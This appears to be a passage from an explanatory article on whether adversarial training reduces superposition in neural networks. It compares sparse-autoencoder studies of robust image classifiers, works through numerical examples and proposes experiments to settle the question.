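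The result also limits how much adversarial training can separate features in neurons that are mixed in the ordinary sense, with large weights on several features. In this theory, a neuron can end up mixed in this way if its random starting weights favoured those features. Adversarial training changes only a vanishing share of the layer's total squared weight, so it can't separate large features in more than a small part of the layer. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training mostly neither adds nor removes features, whereas Elimadi's networks dropped 70 out of 100. These findings may not conflict, because Allen-Zhu and Li's features all matter about equally to the label and have plenty of neurons.

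### A test that would measure the neurons

These theories explain how adversarial training could make neurons more monosemantic in layers without superposition. The toy experiments show that adversarial training reduces superposition, but in layers whose units have no reason to be monosemantic. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adversarially trains a ReLU layer with more features than neurons and then counts the features each neuron represents.

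The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues would be a good starting point, because its task requires the hidden ReLU. The correct output is also easy to recalculate after an attack, so training would not penalise the network for responding correctly to a changed input. With 100 features, the network needs 200 neurons to handle each feature separately, so researchers could compare a hidden layer of 40 neurons, which is too small for this, with one of 400. The width could even change the direction of the result, since Bereska and colleagues found that higher capacity shifted the effect of adversarial training from removing features towards adding them.

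Each robust network would need an ordinary network for comparison, with the same starting weights, data and length of training. For both, researchers would record how many features the network recovers, how much those features overlap and how many each neuron responds to. They should combine the one-feature test with a test on realistic inputs, so that faint mixtures show up. For clustered data, a possible measure, from *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), is the share of a ReLU neuron's total activation energy that comes from a single cluster. In the paper's ordinary ReLU network, about a third of the neurons that specialised in one cluster still got half or more of their energy from other clusters.

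If adversarial training works by removing superposition, it should make neurons more monosemantic in the crowded layer and change little in the roomy one. If it works by separating mixed neurons, it should also improve the roomy layer, provided that ordinary training leaves mixed neurons there. To help interpret an improvement in the crowded layer, researchers could train a third network in the ordinary way on only the features that the robust network kept. If its neurons were as monosemantic as the robust network's, dropping features would be enough to explain the improvement.

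## Measuring superposition in image classifiers before and after adversarial training

In a toy network, researchers can calculate the number of features per dimension from the weights because they chose the features. Nobody has a list of the features in an image classifier, so its superposition can only be estimated. Two teams did this with sparse autoencoders in 2025 and reached different conclusions. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition. Bereska and colleagues, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, found that it can reduce or increase the number of features, depending on the task and the size of the network.

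### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. If $h$ is the activation of a layer with $N$ neurons, the autoencoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=\sum_{i=1}^{D}z_i\,d_i.$$

The directions $d_1,\ldots,d_D$ form the dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. The number $z_i$ is how active entry $i$ is on this input. Training adjusts the weights and the dictionary to minimise

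$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most entries of $z$ inactive. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, and sets the rest to zero. If the network builds its activations from a few features at a time, the dictionary with the lowest loss should consist of the directions of those features.

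Superposition makes this harder even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose an autoencoder has the three correct directions for layer (a) of the first table and reads each feature with a dot product and no bias. As before, it recovers a single feature exactly, but two features together only at half strength. When the first two features are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), which leaves an error with a quarter of the activation's squared length. The reconstruction would be exact if the two directions were at right angles.

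An autoencoder's dictionary is only a guess at the network's features. It may split one feature into several entries, merge several into one, or miss some. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the features the network uses.

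The estimated number of features also depends on the measurement settings. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. In a small network with 64 hidden neurons, the estimate kept growing with the dictionary size when the penalty was weak ($\lambda=0.01$). It levelled off when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or more, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. They recommend using the estimate to compare networks measured with identical settings, not as a literal count.

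Counting the independent directions in which a layer's activations vary would be simpler and avoid these choices, but it can't detect superposition. The activations of $N$ neurons can vary in at most $N$ independent directions, so the count can never exceed the number of neurons.

### Robust ImageNet networks are easier to reconstruct

Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training in which the attacker could change an image by a Euclidean (L2) distance of up to 1, 3 or 5. They standardised each network's activations so that differences in scale would not affect the comparison, then trained autoencoders on the outputs of the network's four main stages, with a dictionary eight times as wide as the layer.

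With $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because superposition makes reconstruction harder in three ways. At a fixed layer width, more superposition means more features for the dictionary to cover. With more features, more are also active on a typical input. And when directions are crowded together, the autoencoder confuses one feature with another or misses weak ones, as in the two-dimensional example.

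(They give the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048, which are those of the larger ResNet-50. Stevinson and colleagues give ResNet-18's final width as 512. This would change the size of the dictionaries but not the comparison, since all the networks have the same shape.)

A second experiment measured how many dictionary entries were active on ordinary photographs and on photographs altered by a one-step or many-step attack. The one-step attack moves an image once in the direction that raises the loss, and the many-step attack is projected gradient descent. Each count is averaged over 100,000 images.

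| Part of the network | Ordinary photographs | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The many-step attack nearly tripled the number of active entries in the last stage, from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis expected an increase, since an attack that exploits interference nudges many features at once. These counts must come from the autoencoders they also trained with an L1 penalty, because a TopK autoencoder with $k=32$ never has more than 32 active entries.

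The result fits that account, but there is another possible explanation. An autoencoder learns to represent ordinary activations with a few entries, so any unfamiliar activation may need more, whether or not the attack exploited interference. Random changes that moved the activations equally far would help test this. If they raised the count just as much, the increase would be little evidence of interference. The one-step attack hardly changed the count in the last stage, so it would also help to know how often that attack fooled the network. The experiment compares attacked photographs with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training reduces superposition.

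### What else could lower the error

Gorton and Lewis wrote that their conclusion could be avoided only if some other change lowered the reconstruction error independently of superposition. They said they had no hypotheses about what this change could be, but there are at least two plausible candidates.

The autoencoder's error can fall without any reduction in superposition if fewer features are present at a time. Suppose a layer of 512 neurons represents 100 features, all at right angles, so it has no superposition. Each input contains 40 of them at equal strength, and the autoencoder has found all 100 directions. With $k=32$, it has to leave out eight of the 40, so it misses 8/40, or 20 per cent, of the activation's squared length. If adversarial training reduces the number present to 36, it leaves out only four and misses 4/36, or 11 per cent.

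In toy networks, superposition increases as features become rarer. A layer could therefore pack more features into each dimension and still become easier to reconstruct, because fewer features are present at a time.

The other candidate is a lower effective dimension, meaning that fewer directions account for most of the variance in the activations. In the same example, suppose adversarial training halves the strength of a fifth of the features, so a typical input contains 32 strong features and eight weak ones. The autoencoder leaves out the weak ones and misses 2/34, or 6 per cent. The layer still represents 100 features in the same directions.

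A lower effective dimension can also occur with more interference. Stronger weight decay seemed to cause both in Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, and those shrunken representations might well have been easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

Both candidates are realistic for robust classifiers. Adversarial training makes the first-layer filters of some networks smoother, so less fine noise reaches the later layers. Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, and may keep less information about each one. If they had stopped representing some features, the error would fall, but whether superposition also fell would depend on whether the ordinary network had more features than dimensions.

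A later experiment found both lower reconstruction error and lower effective dimension in an adversarially trained language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens, either normally or with attacks on the vectors that represent the tokens. The comparison is fairer than most because all the copies started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps. With a dictionary of 12,288 entries, of which an average of 32 were active at a time, reconstruction error was 2.65 per cent lower for the adversarially trained model. The variance of its activations was also concentrated in fewer directions, and more so with stronger adversarial training.

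Elimadi describes the robust model's activations as simpler but doesn't claim to have measured superposition. The robust model's mechanism wasn't always simpler. Reproducing 95 per cent of each model's ability to pick the right name out of two took 2,000 internal connections in the robust model and 16,000 in the ordinary one, but reproducing 70 per cent took 1,000 in the robust model and 512 in the ordinary one.

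Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that reconstruction error is a proxy that may not capture everything that matters, and that nobody can yet directly change the superposition in a real network to see how its robustness changes. They also accept that adversarial examples may have several causes, but say the evidence strongly suggests that superposition is a major one. In a footnote, they argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if somebody later explains the result another way. That is fair, but the credit depends on how surprising the result is. Somebody who thought that adversarial training only removed noise and non-robust features would also have predicted lower reconstruction error.

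### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues set out to measure the number of features itself. They add up how active each dictionary entry is over a large sample of inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives each entry a share $p_i$. The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad F=e^{H(p)}.$$

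Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat. Species with few members add little to this number. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of neurons, $N$, and say there is superposition when $F/N$ is above 1.

Take a dictionary with four entries whose total activations over the sample are 40, 20, 10 and 10. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so

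$$H=0.5\ln 2+0.25\ln 4+2\times 0.125\ln 8\approx 1.21,\qquad F\approx 3.36.$$

In a layer of two neurons, $F/N$ is 1.68. If all four entries had the same total, $F$ would be 4 and the ratio would be 2.

$F$ can therefore rise without the network gaining a feature. If adversarial training made the four features equally active, $F$ would rise from 3.36 to 4, even though the number of features and their directions stayed the same. The ratio can also fall below 1 when a layer has more features than dimensions. For example, four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an $F$ of 2.56, so the ratio in a layer of three neurons is 0.85.

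To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks, each with 20 features and five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. They then trained autoencoders on the activations, and the resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the toy networks' weights. Calculating features per dimension from the autoencoders' weights did not work, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where they expected 1 to 4.

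This is good evidence that the measure tracks changes in superposition caused by sparsity. But none of the toy networks in this check was trained adversarially, and adversarial training could alter the activations in other ways.

The scale of the activations may distort the measurement. If a single feature has strength $s$ along a dictionary direction of length 1, the autoencoder's loss is $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With the penalty of 0.1 that Bereska and colleagues used, a feature weaker than 0.05 therefore doesn't register. If adversarial training doubles every activation in the layer, a feature of strength 0.04 becomes one of 0.08 and is counted, although the network represents the same features as before. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which guards against this. Bereska and colleagues don't mention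 doing so.

### Some networks gain features and others lose them

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable, which implies that adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). They varied task difficulty by training the networks to distinguish 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes. They also varied network size. The simplest networks had one hidden layer with 8 to 512 neurons, or 8 to 64 filters in the convolutional version, and they scaled a ResNet-18 from a quarter of its normal width to double.

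For each network, they measured how $F$ changed as the attacker's budget in training increased, on both ordinary and attacked images. With two classes, adversarial training usually increased the number of effective features, up to twofold. With ten classes, the number generally fell, by up to 60 per cent, and early layers tended to lose the most. Networks also lost more features on Fashion-MNIST than on the easier MNIST.

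Width had the opposite effect to difficulty. Networks with only eight neurons or filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons or 64 filters gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help resist attacks, while networks without it necessarily lose some features. They call these conditions abundance and scarcity.

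In ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, the effect of adversarial training depended on depth. The early layers lost up to half of their effective features, the middle layers stayed about the same, and the deep layers gained up to fourfold. In a network a quarter as wide, the growth in the deep layers disappeared and the early losses were smaller. Averaged over the layers, the trend towards growth strengthened steadily with width, although this is based on only four widths. Bereska and colleagues speculate that small changes to an image easily disturb early layers, which process simple patterns, while deep layers, which carry more of the meaning, can safely represent more features.

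The number of effective features can increase without an increase in superposition. These figures only compare each robust network with its ordinary counterpart, so they don't show whether $F/N$ rose above 1. The dictionary had $4N$ entries, and $F$ can't exceed that number. A layer whose count quadrupled therefore started with at most $N$ effective features, which by this measure means it had no superposition before adversarial training. If it started at $0.2N$, it ended at $0.8N$ and still had none. Part of the growth may come from networks using dimensions that were previously unused.

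Several patterns don't fit the explanation of abundance and scarcity, and Bereska and colleagues say they can't explain them:

- With three classes, a budget of 0.1 often increased the number of features, while 0.3 reduced it below its starting value. A single straight line fitted through all the budgets, which is how they summarised each network, hides this reversal.
- The gap between the counts on ordinary and attacked images was sometimes negligible and sometimes large.
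- Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, although the easier task should have left more room.
- In fully connected networks the first layer lost the most features, and in convolutional networks the second did.
- The results were statistically clearer for convolutional networks (p below 0.02) than for fully connected ones (p about 0.09).

### Why the two studies might disagree

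| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes |
| Networks | ResNet-18 at one width | Small networks and ResNet-18, at several widths |
| Attack in training | L2 distance of up to 1, 3 or 5 per image | Budgets of up to 0.3, probably per pixel |
| Layers | The four main stages | All the main layers, from first to last |
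| Autoencoder | TopK, 8 entries per neuron, standardised activations | L1 penalty, 4 entries per neuron |
| Measure | Reconstruction error with 8, 16 or 32 active entries | Effective features, $F$ |
| Result in robust networks | Lower error | More features or fewer, depending on task and width |

The difference in datasets could reconcile the two results. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 has to compute 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, as Stevinson and colleagues point out. Bereska and colleagues' account would predict scarcity there, so a robust ImageNet network should lose features, in agreement with Gorton and Lewis. The two results would then conflict only for easy tasks and wide networks, which Gorton and Lewis didn't test. This explanation is the most attractive because it follows from a trend that Bereska and colleagues measured, but it extrapolates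 that trend from ten classes to 1,000.

The studies might also disagree because they measured different things. Reconstruction error with a fixed $k$ depends heavily on how many features are present at a time, whereas $F$ depends on how many the network uses over the whole sample. In the earlier example, a layer of 512 neurons represents 100 features, 40 of them present on each input. Suppose that after adversarial training it represents 200 equally active features, with 36 present at a time. The features are at right angles both before and after the training, so neither network has any superposition. But the reconstruction error at $k=32$ falls from 20 to 11 per cent, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition, and $F$ rises from 100 to 200, which Bereska and colleagues would read as more.

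Differences in the attacks are harder to assess. An L2 budget limits the total change to an image, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few places. Bereska and colleagues don't name their type of budget, but their step sizes are typical of attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Attack strength matters too, since the networks with three classes gained features at one budget and lost them at another. On CIFAR-10 the budgets were probably well below the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper lists. In the steepest ResNet-18 trend, the feature count rose by nearly 80 times its original value per unit of budget. At that rate, a budget of 0.1 would produce about nine times the original count, more than twice the largest growth they report.

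The choice of layers alone can't explain the disagreement, because both teams studied the full depth of ResNet-18. Their results agree in the early layers, where one study found fewer effective features and the other found lower error. In the deep layers, however, Bereska and colleagues found growth of up to fourfold, while Gorton and Lewis inferred a reduction.

Applying both measures to the same networks would separate these possibilities. The robust ImageNet classifiers that Gorton and Lewis used are publicly available, so somebody could calculate $F$ for them, using standardised activations and the same dictionary for every network. If $F$ fell in the deep layers, the difference in the data would be the likely explanation. If $F$ rose while the reconstruction error fell, the two measures must reflect different properties. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison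 or a replication of either study on image classifiers. In the earlier paper on toy networks, Elimadi proposed testing real networks with sparse autoencoders next, and Stevinson and colleagues left the question of how adversarial training affects the arrangement of features to future work.

### Clearer neurons in layers with more features

Growth in the number of features is hard to reconcile with the view that robust networks are easier to interpret because they have less superposition. Engstrom and colleagues got their clear pictures of single neurons from the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50, and Bereska and colleagues found the most growth in the deep layers of ResNet-18. If robust networks of both architectures have clear neurons in their deep layers, then at least some neurons became clearer while their layer came to represent more features, and less superposition can't be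 the reason they did.

If the growth happened in layers with spare dimensions, it need not have caused superposition. A layer that goes from $0.2N$ to $0.8N$ effective features can still give each feature its own neuron. But the ordinary network then had no superposition in those layers either, so removing superposition can't be what made the neurons clearer.

Bereska and colleagues offer two other ways to make sense of the growth. Adversarial training may replace shortcuts that people can't recognise with a larger number of features that they can. This resembles the explanation based on non-robust features, in which the kind of feature matters more than the number. Alternatively, only networks that lose features may become easier to interpret. Adversarial training adds features to a wide network trained on an easy task, so that network's neurons should become clearer if the first idea is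 right but not if the second is.

We can't decide between them from either study, because neither measured how interpretable individual neurons are. Gorton and Lewis cite Engstrom and colleagues for the claim that robust neurons match concepts people understand, and Bereska and colleagues say that measuring interpretability is beyond the scope of their method. The two measures also don't detect how features line up with neurons. If a layer is rotated, an autoencoder can rotate its dictionary to match, and the reconstruction error and $F$ stay the same.

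Both teams could, however, get a rough count of concepts per neuron from the autoencoders they have already trained. Each dictionary direction has an entry for every neuron, which is how strongly one estimated feature activates that neuron. A single neuron's entries across the dictionary therefore show which features activate it, as a row of $W$ does in a toy network. A person would still have to check whether those features were unrelated, since an autoencoder that had split "dog" into five breeds would make a simple dog detector look polysemantic.
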